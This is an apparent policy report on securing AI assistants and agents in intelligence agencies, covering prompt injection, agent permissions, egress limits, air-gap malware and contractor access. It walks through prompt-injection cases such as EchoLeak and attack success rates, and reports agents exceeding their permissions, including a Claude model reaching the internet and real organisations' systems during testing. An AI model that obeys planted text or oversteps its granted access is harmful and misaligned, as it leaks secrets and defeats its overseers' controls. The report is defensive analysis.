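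Section 408 of H.R. 5167, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), would have given the president 180 days to issue common policies for all the intelligence agencies on training AI systems with classified information. As far as was practicable and consistent with protecting the data, the policies were to maximise the amount available for training, including data "classified at the most sensitive levels".

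Congress left Section 408 out of the intelligence act it passed in December 2025, which is Division F of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The act kept other AI provisions from the House bill in altered form, including a ban on the Chinese application DeepSeek and an order for the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* does not discuss training on classified data either, although it tells agencies to follow the directions in the House committee's report on the bill.

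The act may also make memorisation a bigger problem, because it requires each intelligence agency to adopt a policy that promotes sharing its AI models and their weights with other agencies, as far as the protection of sources and methods allows. An agency that shares a model trained on its secret reports may be sharing the reports too. To apply the exception for sources and methods, it needs to know what the model was trained on. The explanatory statement helps with this because the two intelligence committees want agencies to document where training data came from, to the extent that the information is readily available.

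### How an outsider borrows an insider's rights

Even if the model contains no secrets and the retrieval system checks every permission, an outsider may be able to use the analyst's access through prompt injection. This works because a model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one stream of text. Developers label each part and train the model to follow only the developer and the user, but the model can still treat a sentence in a document as a command. The attacker doesn't need an account and only has to write something that the assistant will later read for someone who has one.

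In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retrieval system could fetch the email along with confidential files. The instructions made the model put some of the confidential text into the address of an image. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent the text to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

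Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw and said that no customers had been affected. The flaw is still worrying because the permission check worked. Copilot fetched only files that the employee had a right to see, but an attacker could still obtain them.

Spy agencies are unusually exposed to planted text because much of what they collect was written by their adversaries. If a foreign service suspects that an agency is intercepting one of its email accounts, it can send planted instructions to that account and let the agency copy them into its own document store. On an isolated secret network, the instructions may have no way to send data out, but they could still make the assistant leave facts out of a summary, or make an AI agent move restricted files to a folder that an accomplice can open.

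Insiders can use similar tricks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad rights to change files. A malicious employee from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent does both, deleting the evidence. The attack requires no technical skill and works because the agent checks its own permissions and not those of the person asking.

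### How often the attacks work

A single prompt injection attempt usually fails, but attackers can make many. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. When the researchers turned the best attacks into a standard test, nearly all the agents they tried broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much more resistant.

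Developers have since lowered the rates for some products. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on an early version of its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November it had cut the rate to about 1% in a different test with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, but it warned that this was still a meaningful risk. If the assistant's retrieval system returned one planted report for 500 questions, a 1% success rate would mean that about five of the answers followed the attacker's instructions.

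A low rate may also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A foreign intelligence service would adapt its attacks too, although it might not be able to watch the results as closely as a researcher can. An agency should therefore assume that some injections will work and limit what the model can do when one succeeds.

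Under a rule Meta published in October 2025, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, accessing sensitive data, and changing things or communicating externally. The assistant needs the first two to do its job, so it should have the third only when a person is supervising it.

Software can also separate planning from reading. In a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, one model sees only the user's request and writes the plan. Another reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. The design completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Planted text can still falsify a summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. When the files are secret, that protection seems worth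 the loss of some usefulness.

### An account for every agent

If 50 AI agents share one account, the agency can't tell from the log which one opened a file, or suspend one without stopping the other 49. The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not on the register.

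An identity is useful only if the agent's permissions are narrow. When an agent works for an analyst, the system should combine three limits:

permitted access = analyst's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ what the task needs

The symbol ∩ means keeping only what appears in every set. Suppose the analyst may read the shipping, satellite and port databases, and the agent may read the satellite, port and personnel databases. If the task needs only the port database, the agent gets only that. The analyst can't use the agent to reach personnel files, and text planted by an attacker can't make it read the satellite database. An agent that starts another agent should be able to pass on only the access it has. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges and require every delegation to be recorded and to expire.

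Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use one stolen from an AI agent. A credential that works for a year gives an outsider plenty of time to explore, while one that works for 15 minutes may expire before anyone can use it by hand. However, automated tools can do a lot in 15 minutes, and an intruder who controls the agent's computer can wait for the next credential. Expiry doesn't protect against prompt injection, because the agent itself carries out the attacker's instructions with a valid credential.

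Attestation is a signed report from hardware that proves which software is running. The Five Eyes agencies want agents to use it to prove that their code is unmodified, but attestation doesn't stop an unmodified agent from reading a malicious document.

Permissions also need to be enforced outside the model, since an agent may look for a way round a restriction to finish its task. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test at leading developers went beyond their intended access. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% said they had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey. The 53% figure could also cover anything from an agent opening one wrong folder to an agent deleting a database.

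### Read-only access and human approval

The assistant's agents should have read-only access by default. An agent that has to save a draft can have its own folder, so that it doesn't change the original reports. Read-only access prevents most tampering and makes mistakes easy to undo. It protects secrets less well, because a spy agency is often harmed simply by someone reading its information. EchoLeak did not require Copilot to have permission to change files. Copilot's ability to display an image was enough to send data out, so an agency has to look for hidden ways of communicating even in tools that seem only to read.

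The Five Eyes agencies want a person to approve actions that could do serious damage before an agent takes them. Their examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs before the agent can proceed. The designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent, because planted text could mislead it into judging a dangerous action harmless.

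An agency can't ask people to approve every step an AI agent takes. If 2,000 analysts each give an agent ten tasks a day and each task takes 30 steps, the agents take 600,000 steps a day. If one step in 1,000 needs approval, 30 approvers would each make 20 decisions a day. Even 20 may be too many, given how readily people approve routine requests. The agency could reduce the number by removing dangerous abilities that agents rarely need.

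The approval screen should use ordinary software to show the real command and the files it affects. If it shows the agent's own explanation instead, a prompt injection that deceives the agent can also deceive the approver.

The Five Eyes agencies suggest that several AI agents approve actions of moderate risk, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents may catch ordinary mistakes, but it is weaker against text planted by an attacker. The reviewing agents may have to read the same document, and Zou and colleagues found that attacks on one model often worked on others. Two approvals from copies of the same model should therefore count as one.

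### Who can see what agents are doing

Approval covers only the actions someone thought to list, so agencies also need a record of the rest. The Five Eyes agencies recommend logging agents' tool use, decisions and changes of privilege, but admit that the logs can be enormous and repetitive. To be useful, the assistant's logs would need at least to link each action to the agent, the analyst who asked for it and the documents the model had read before acting. Investigators could then trace a strange request back to the planted report that caused it.

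There is little good evidence on how many organisations keep such records. In FedScoop, Barlet quoted a figure of 44% for organisations with little or no view of their agents. That figure came from a bulletin by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's Behavioral Threat Analysis Center. It appears to come originally from a survey that the Ponemon Institute carried out for DTEX, which sells monitoring software.

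The summary in DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) gives 44% as the answer to a different question, the share who believed that malicious use of AI agents would increase the risk of data theft. For the share of organisations with minimal or no visibility, it gives only "nearly half". Both answers may be 44%, or someone may have attached the number to the wrong question, so "nearly half" is safer to quote.

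The survey is also a poor guide to security agencies. Ponemon questioned 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific, and chose only organisations that had already suffered a serious insider incident. The survey ended in September 2025, before much of the growth in agents. Only 19% of the organisations used AI agents in daily work, so some of those that could not see what agents were doing may have had few to monitor.

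### Low-risk tasks in secret work

Besides recommending safeguards, the Five Eyes agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." Almost nothing an intelligence agency does with secret files meets that description. Yet the NSA, one of the six authors, is experimenting with Mythos, and the CIA and Army Cyber Command are turning to agents.

The authors seem to see the restriction as temporary. They advise starting with low-risk tasks and expanding gradually, and they ask for caution until security practices and standards mature. Much of their advice, such as requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, would also be unnecessary if agents never did anything important. It is less plausible that they mean the restriction only for ordinary businesses, because they also address governments and mention agents in the defence sector in their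 first sentence.

The measured success rates of prompt injection support the restriction. Agencies have reasons not to wait before using agents, since they collect more than their staff can read and rivals will use agents regardless, but these reasons do not make agents safer. The agencies that wrote the restriction have not explained publicly how their own use of agents fits with it.

Staff deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, the military's main AI platform, in its first five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The platform holds no classified data, but it is approved for controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts because it is sensitive. Many of the agents may be quite limited. In September an official complained to Vincent of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil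 or connect it to an email inbox. That is hard to reconcile with the large total unless the total includes simple assistants with saved instructions.

The agency can choose tasks in which the assistant would do less harm if deceived, though it can't make the assistant's data less sensitive.

| Task | What the agent can read | What it can change | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a draft for style | One draft | Nothing | The analyst reviews the suggestions |
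| Research a question | Databases that the analyst may read and the task needs | One draft folder | The analyst checks the sources |
| Correct reports in the document store | The reports due for correction | Reports that other analysts rely on | A person approves each batch, and the store keeps the originals |
| Send files to another network | The files chosen for release | What leaves the network | People make the transfer, not the agent |

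All four tasks involve secret data, so a strict reading of the advice would rule them all out. The first seems defensible anyway, because planted text could do little more than spoil one draft. The second is the job the agency bought the assistant for, and it is acceptable only if the permission checks work and analysts actually open the sources. The agency should delay the third until it has tested the agent against people trying to deceive it.

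The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would order a review of whether the intelligence agencies' systems for managing access are adequate for the information that AI agents use. The Director of National Intelligence would also have to issue guidance on using agents and tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it.

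## Hardening the network boundary

If an attacker tricks an AI agent into collecting secret files, those files still have to leave the agency's network before a foreign service can read them. The simplest way to keep them inside is an air gap, which means that the protected system has no connection to outside networks. An air gap also prevents someone on the internet from using a stolen password, because they cannot reach the login page.

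Few working networks are completely isolated. SIPRNet, which the Pentagon uses for information classified up to secret, is separate from the internet, but its users need news, satellite images and software updates from outside, and must send finished reports to troops and allies on other networks. Each of these needs creates a route through the boundary, as does any remote connection a supplier uses for maintenance. The agency has to limit the number of routes and inspect what moves along them.

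### A file on its way in

In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote down the rules for such routes in mathematical form for the US Air Force. Under their model, nobody may read information above their own level or write information to a level below it. An unclassified file can therefore move up to a secret network without the move itself exposing any secrets, but the file may contain something harmful.

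Suppose the agency wants to add a foreign newspaper article, saved as a PDF, to the assistant's document store. An employee on the unclassified network submits it to a cross-domain solution, a device that checks and limits data passing between networks of different classification. The device confirms that the file is a PDF and scans it for known malware. Because a PDF can contain small programs, the device then extracts the words and pictures and builds a new, plainer file from them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this kind of conversion because software can check a simple file much more reliably than a complex one. The conversion leaves behind malware hidden in the structure of the original, but it does not remove a prompt injection, which consists of ordinary words that the device copies with the rest of the text.

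The new file can then cross a one-way link, also called a data diode. The sending machine has a light source at one end of an optical fibre, and the receiving machine has only a light sensor at the other. No software flaw or stolen password can make data flow backwards, because the receiver has no light source.

The drawback is that the receiver can't report that part of the file is missing. If the sender splits a 10-megabyte file into 10,000 pieces, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of getting lost, the whole file arrives intact only about 90% of the time. If the sender transmits everything twice, the chance that some piece goes missing both times is about one in a million, but the transfer takes twice as long.

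A one-way link into the network stops theft along that route but doesn't keep malware out. An outsider can't get in through a link that only sends data out, such as one that carries a power plant's readings to a monitoring centre. If an agency installs one link in each direction, an attacker who controls machines on both sides can use the pair to communicate in both directions.

Some offices have no such device, so staff carry files across on USB drives or discs. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, recommends disabling USB ports on every isolated computer that doesn't need one, cleaning drives before anyone plugs them in, and blocking programs from running directly from a drive. In the imagined agency, this would mean disabling the ports on all 2,000 analysts' computers and keeping a few supervised transfer stations. The NSA's data transfer agents do a similar job, though their number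 grew when it was supposed to shrink.

### A file on its way out

Sending a file to a less secret network is harder because it breaks the second of Bell and LaPadula's rules, so a trusted person or device has to make an exception each time. Suppose an analyst wants to give an ally a two-page summary of changes at the naval base. The analyst removes anything that points to a source, gives the summary a lower classification and submits it. Once a reviewer has read and approved it, the cross-domain solution checks that the label permits the transfer, searches the text for forbidden terms such as code names, strips out hidden data such as tracked changes, and keeps a copy.

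These checks work well against carelessness but less well against a determined insider, because the device can't check whether a label is right and a search for code names won't find a paraphrase. Pictures can also hide data. A 12-megapixel photograph has 36 million colour values, and changing the last binary digit of each one makes no visible difference but can store 4.5 megabytes, enough for several books. Recompressing a picture destroys most data hidden this way, so the device should recompress every image.

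AI is likely to add to the reviewers' work. If the assistant lets analysts draft summaries in minutes, reviewers will receive more of them and may start to approve without reading carefully, as other approvers do. Labels are often poor already. ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems*, which summarises a discussion among American federal officials, reports that gaps in how agencies classify and tag data make it hard to control what AI systems do with it.

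### Slowing down a theft

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time. It doesn't have to recognise secret material, so hiding or encrypting the data does not defeat it. The time a thief needs is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

One terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits, because a byte has eight bits. At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network, a thief could copy the weights out in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

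| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Weights of a smaller model | 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| A file of changes to a model | 200 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 27 minutes |
| An intelligence file | 10 megabytes | Less than a tenth of a second | 80 seconds |

The cap protects weights far better than documents. It slows the theft of both by a factor of 1,000, but stealing the weights would then take 93 days, which gives the agency a good chance to notice, while the intelligence file would take 80 seconds, which gives it almost no chance. Lowering the cap further would not save the documents. At 10 kilobits per second, the file would take 2.2 hours to leave and many legitimate transfers would be impractical, but an informant's name would still get out in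 a fraction of a second.

Limits on outbound traffic suit model weights because a model server has little reason to send much out. Suppose the 2,000 analysts each ask 50 questions a day and each answer takes up 3 kilobytes, for a total of 300 megabytes a day. Even a limit of 1 megabit per second would allow 10.8 gigabytes a day, 36 times that amount. If the agency capped the server at twice its normal traffic, a thief would need more than four and a half years to remove a terabyte. Anthropic adopted early egress limits for its weights in May 2025 for the same reason, along with two-party approval.

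But a thief can make the weights smaller. Storing each number with a quarter of the digits cuts the size by three quarters, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the transfer time from 93 days to 23. When an agency adapts a commercial model, the developer may also save the changes as a small separate file. If the assistant's engineers did this, whatever the model learned from the old secret reports would be in the 200-megabyte file, which a thief could send out in 27 minutes. An egress limit would then give the agency's secrets little protection, even though it would still protect the commercial part of the model well.

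The cap also has to cover every route out. Ten servers with separate limits of 1 megabit per second can together send a terabyte in nine days. Backups need a fast connection, so the agency has to exempt them from the cap, and an insider who knows this could use the exemption. A terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive. The man who stole the CIA's hacking tools took at least 180 gigabytes, which would have taken almost 17 days to send at 1 megabit per second, but he copied the data where no network limit applied.

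### Dividing the network inside the boundary

An intruder who gets past the boundary of an undivided network can try to connect to every machine on it. Segmentation splits the network into parts and allows only listed connections between them. If the agency has 2,000 analysts' computers and 50 servers, an intruder on one analyst's computer can reach 2,049 other machines. If that computer needs only the assistant's question page, the login directory and a print server, the agency can block its connections to everything else. To reach the document store, the intruder then has to take over the server behind the question page, which takes time and gives the monitoring staff another chance to notice.

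Segmentation also lets an agency accept different risks in different parts of its network. In November 2026, Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who runs the Pentagon's network agency and the command that defends its networks, said he would let an Army corps commander take risks with unchecked data inside the commander's own part of the network, according to Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*. The data would have to pass through a security device before reaching the wider SIPRNet, so that it didn't endanger everyone else.

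Shared services are the weak point of a segmented network because the login directory, the backup system and the server that distributes software updates usually connect to every segment. An intruder who controls one of them can bypass most of the divisions. AI agents add more connections, since an agent that searches five databases needs a route to each. The agency can open each route only for the task that needs it, so that the agent's server does not become another shared service.

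### Checking every request

GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, defines zero trust as a set of principles under which organisations verify everything that tries to access their systems, whether it comes from outside or inside. Traditional networks, by contrast, check people at the edge and then largely trust them.

When an analyst asks to open the port log, software called a policy enforcement point holds the request. It checks who the analyst is, whether the computer belongs to the agency and has its latest security updates, and whether the analyst's role covers that file. If every check passes, it opens a connection to that file and nothing else. Each new request goes through the same checks. If someone reports at noon that the computer was stolen, requests from it should fail a moment later, even though the analyst logged in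 at nine.

Checking a user's identity, computer and role before granting each request makes a stolen password less useful, because the thief also needs an approved computer and can open only what that user could. The checks are less effective against an insider, who passes all of them. They also give attackers a new target, since whoever controls the software that runs them can approve their own requests.

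### How far American networks have got

The United States has published the most about adopting zero trust on military networks. The defence authorisation act for the 2022 fiscal year required the Pentagon to plan for it across its networks, including the classified ones, according to DoD OIG, the Pentagon's inspector general. The Pentagon then set a "target level" of 91 outcomes that its agencies and services must achieve on unclassified and secret networks by September 30, 2027. DefenseScoop reported that an advanced level adds 61 more, and slides by Resnick (2025), of the Pentagon's zero-trust office, give 2032 as its deadline. The timetable on the slides does not mention top secret systems, where agencies keep much of their most sensitive intelligence.

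In February 2025 the Pentagon had completed 14% of the target-level zero trust activities across its 58 components, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). It had published its zero trust strategy 27 months earlier and had 31 months left, so it needed to work more than five times as fast. The deadline looked optimistic but still possible to meet, because one large purchase can complete the same activity at hundreds of sites.

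Later figures measure different things. MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities* reported that by June 2026 more than 500 sites were using Thunderdome, the zero-trust system run by Stanton's agency. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation* reported that by December the agency had moved more than 900 sites onto a common network with about 10,000 users at the secret level, but about 15 other networks still had to merge into it. In the same article, Ryan McArthur, a Pentagon technology official, complained of having to make decisions from three-month-old spreadsheets. He said the Pentagon and the services run several separate systems for managing identities and privileged access. Zero trust depends on knowing who is requesting access, so these separate systems may delay it more than any shortage of security devices.

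Evidence about particular programmes is also mixed. GAO (2025) found that four major Pentagon IT programmes had no plans to adopt zero trust by the deadline. An official at the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA said that 20 of 24 such programmes had begun by 2025, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). The two counts may well describe the same 24 programmes. "Begun" is a low standard, and the official added that agencies must now show that zero trust limits attackers' movements, not just that they have installed the tools. Of the 22 civilian agencies that GAO examined, 17 had not fully addressed federal guidance in their plans as of August 2026.

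None of these figures shows the intelligence agencies separately. The NSA is part of the Pentagon and falls under its policy, but the totals don't show the NSA's own progress. The CIA is outside the Pentagon, and its progress could be much better or much worse.

Running such a network is also difficult. Stanton told the November conference that it would be "a dream" to expect a military command to operate one without training its staff. A wrong rule can cut people off from data they need during an operation, and the quickest remedy is often to allow everything temporarily, which removes the protection.

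### Malware that crosses air gaps

Isolated networks have suffered infections for at least two decades. In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB drive into an American military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that the malware, agent.btz, spread through both classified and unclassified systems of US Central Command. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency and warned that the code could have passed data to it, but did not say that it had. The Pentagon banned USB drives in November 2008 and allowed limited use again in 2010. Some researchers attribute agent.btz to Turla, a group that many Western governments link to Russia, but others disagree, according to ESET.

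Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, went further and destroyed equipment. It also arrived on a USB drive, and it exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts, the small files that open other files. It eventually wrecked many centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, according to Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems*. A one-way link into the plant would not have stopped Stuxnet, because it carried its instructions with it and sabotage does not require sending data back out.

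In 2021 ESET compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware tools built to cross air gaps. Four of them had become public in the first half of 2020. All 17 attacked Windows, could spy, and used USB drives to cross the gap. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcuts or on a Windows feature that runs a program automatically when someone inserts a drive. About half could only carry data out, so their makers could not send the malware new commands once it was inside.

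Most of the tools work without an accomplice in the building. They infect a computer that has internet access and wait for its user to plug in a drive. ESET found a rarer type that never connects to the internet and appears to need someone on site to prepare the drive, run the malware and bring the results out. Blocking email on the connected computers would hinder only the common type.

A North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 shows how the common type works. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes the steps. The victim opens a malicious shortcut on a connected computer. When the victim next inserts a USB drive, the malware hides the files on it and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names. The victim then takes the drive to an isolated computer and clicks on what looks like a familiar document, which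 infects that machine. The malware copies files from it into a hidden folder on the drive, disguised as the recycle bin. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the malware sends the files to the attackers and picks up new commands. Zscaler did not identify any isolated network that the tools had entered, so the campaign is evidence of what the attackers can do, but not that they have stolen files this way.

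ESET found that a group it calls GoldenJackal attacked isolated systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. The group also used tools that can cross air gaps against a European government body between May 2022 and March 2024.

Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have also demonstrated many stranger ways to get data out, including making a computer leak it through sound, light or radio waves. ESET knew of no confirmed attack that used one, and argued that agencies should deal with USB drives first. That seems right, though the evidence is incomplete because security companies discover malware through reports that their software sends over the internet, and isolated computers send none. One of the tools, USBStealer, dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014, according to SecurityWeek. A radio leak would leave no infected drive to find,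 so researchers would be even less likely to hear of it.

An agency therefore can't use the count of 17 to estimate how often air gaps fail, since nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed or how many the gaps stopped. The 17 cases do show that crossing an air gap takes a specialised tool and usually an employee who carries the drive. An air gap keeps out attackers who lack the patience or the money for this, but a foreign intelligence service may have both.

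### The Mythos test

Malware inside a network needs software flaws to spread, and AI has become very good at finding them. In 2026 American intelligence agencies tested Anthropic's Mythos on classified government systems. Senator Mark Warner disclosed the test at a Senate hearing on June 11, saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. Warner attributed this account to Gen. Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

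On June 23 an unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a more cautious version. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Exploiting a flaw is harder than finding it, particularly when other defences stand behind it. The official did not say that Mythos had failed to exploit the flaws.

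Both accounts are second-hand, and both speakers had reasons to slant them. Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before release, and an alarming result helped his argument. An official would want to reassure people about the security of classified networks. *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, from Straight Arrow News, reports that Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who had quoted Warner's words, later wrote that they should not be read literally. Joshi added that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. The NSA declined to comment. As Constantin points out, the agencies were testing their own defences, though some social media posts presented Warner's words as confirmation that the NSA had been breached.

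The meaning of the result depends on details that the public doesn't have, including which systems the testers chose, how many flaws Mythos found, how serious they were and how much human experts helped. The flaws may have been new, or administrators may have known about them but not yet fixed them. The most important missing detail is where Mythos started. A model on an outside network can't examine a system it has no connection to, so the testers presumably either placed Mythos inside the boundary or gave it copies of the software. If so, they tested how well the networks would resist an intruder who had already crossed the air gap, and the test didn't measure how hard the gap is to cross.

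Even the cautious version should worry an agency that relies on isolation, because it suggests that some classified systems contain flaws that a capable attacker could find in an afternoon once inside. Models other than Mythos can also look for them. In June 2026, more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that Mythos models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", the Associated Press reported. They were arguing against restrictions on the models, but many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for the same work.

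### Slow patches and fast discovery

Isolated networks tend to get security patches late because someone has to bring each patch through the boundary, check it for tampering and test it on old or custom-built software that the supplier has never seen. Administrators may also not know which machines need the patch. The Air Force's chief information security officer, Aaron Bishop, said the industrial control systems on its bases are typically not connected, "so you can't see them every day", according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Air Force Moving Forward with Zero Trust Cyber Policy from Pentagon* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Bishop also said these systems can't simply adopt the zero-trust rules written for office computers.

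Delay used to be easier to defend, because serious flaws appeared at a manageable rate and few attackers could reach the network to use them. A simple formula shows how that changes:

average number of open flaws = flaws that become known per year × days to patch ÷ 365

Suppose 12 serious flaws a year affect the assistant's network. If the agency patches each within 10 days, an intruder will find an open flaw about a third of the time. If patching takes 90 days, about three flaws are open on any given day. If AI raises the rate of discovery tenfold, the slow network will have about 30 open flaws and the fast one about three. The slow network would have to cut its patching delay from 90 days to nine to keep the number of open flaws at three.

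These rates are invented, but the discovery of flaws has sped up. According to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws between April and late May 2026. In the long run this could make everyone safer, because attackers can't use flaws that have been repaired. An isolated network gets that benefit only when it receives the patch. Until then, the patch's release can leave the network less safe, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was repaired, and AI makes this comparison faster.

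The air gap still provides a lot of protection, because open flaws matter only if an attacker can get in. If it stops 99 attackers in 100, a network with 30 open flaws may well be safer than an internet server with three. But attackers who cross the gap will have more flaws to choose from. Many of the tools in ESET's survey could only carry out fixed tasks, but a small AI model takes up a few gigabytes and fits on a USB drive, so future malware could include one and look for flaws without orders from outside. An agency that runs a powerful model on its secret network already has a tool there that can find flaws, and an insider or a planted document might put it to use.

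Patching faster has its own dangers. In November 2026, a patch disrupted the NSA's classified messages for three days. Later that month, Reuters' *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack* reported that a hack had delayed patching. Hackers had used a software flaw to reach the system that controls the Air Force's main cloud platform. After the discovery, a block on updates to applications already running there kept staff from applying fixes just as companies were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws.

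Stanton wants the Pentagon to automate changes to its networks because people can't keep up with attackers who use AI. But he warned that automation is dangerous while the networks are so complicated, because one change can have unexpected effects on military operations. McArthur made the same point, saying, "I can't automate chaos." Simplifying a network takes years. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) advises organisations to strengthen segmentation, isolation and detection now while they plan longer-term upgrades.

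The imagined agency could shorten its delay without automating everything. It could reserve a one-way link for patches so that they don't wait behind newspaper articles, and test each patch the same day on a separate copy of the assistant. It could then install the patch on 20 of the 2,000 analysts' computers, wait a few hours and continue if nothing breaks. For old systems that nobody can patch quickly, it can cut every connection they don't need. It should also run a model like Mythos against its own network regularly, provided it has enough staff to repair the flaws the model finds. A list of unrepaired flaws in a classified network would be one of the most valuable files an insider could steal, and it would be small enough to send out in seconds under any practical egress limit.

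## Access by contractors, cloud providers and model suppliers

An agency can choose and monitor its own administrators and revoke their access, but it has much less control over the outside staff who build and run its AI systems. If the agency moves its AI assistant onto servers that a commercial cloud provider operates for it, five groups of outsiders can affect the system, and most of them will never appear on the agency's own list of accounts.

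| Outsiders | What they can reach | Harm they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrators | The machines that run the model and hold the document store | Read secret text from memory or copy the weights |
| Maintenance engineers | Whatever they are repairing | Slip a harmful command into a genuine repair |
| The model's developer | The weights before delivery, and also the prompts if it hosts the model | Deliver a tampered model or stop supplying it |
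| Outside testers | Anything from the model's answers to its full weights | Leak what they learn or lose the credentials that let them in |
| Data suppliers | Text from which the model will learn | Plant falsehoods or hidden behaviour |

Testers who can only ask a model questions are easy to contain but may miss hidden faults. Letting them study the model's weights can help them find more, but they could also steal the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) divides testers' access into six types, from asking questions to handling training data and computers. It rates each type for seven risks, including theft of the model and access that outlasts the test, and recommends giving testers only the access they need, for a limited time. The paper was written for RUSI, a British defence research institute, with support from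 Google, and considers only private testers of companies' closed models. An agency that hires a firm to attack its assistant must also decide how much access to allow, and it depends on the firm's equipment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a Claude model three times reached the internet while working in or with an outside tester's environment, then got into the systems of real organisations.

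### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held data just below the classified levels, including material that directly supports military operations. Pentagon rules allowed only American citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle such data, so Microsoft put a "digital escort", an American with a security clearance, between the engineer and the network.

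An engineer in China would file a request to work on a fault, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two met on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the Pentagon's system, so the engineer never needed a login.

The escort saw every command but often could not judge what it would do. A working escort told ProPublica that escorts trusted the engineers not to be malicious, "but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said an escort would have no idea if a script named "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful. A staffing contractor advertised escort jobs that started at $18 an hour and required a secret clearance, with technical skills listed only as desirable. The contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges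 a month with staff in China.

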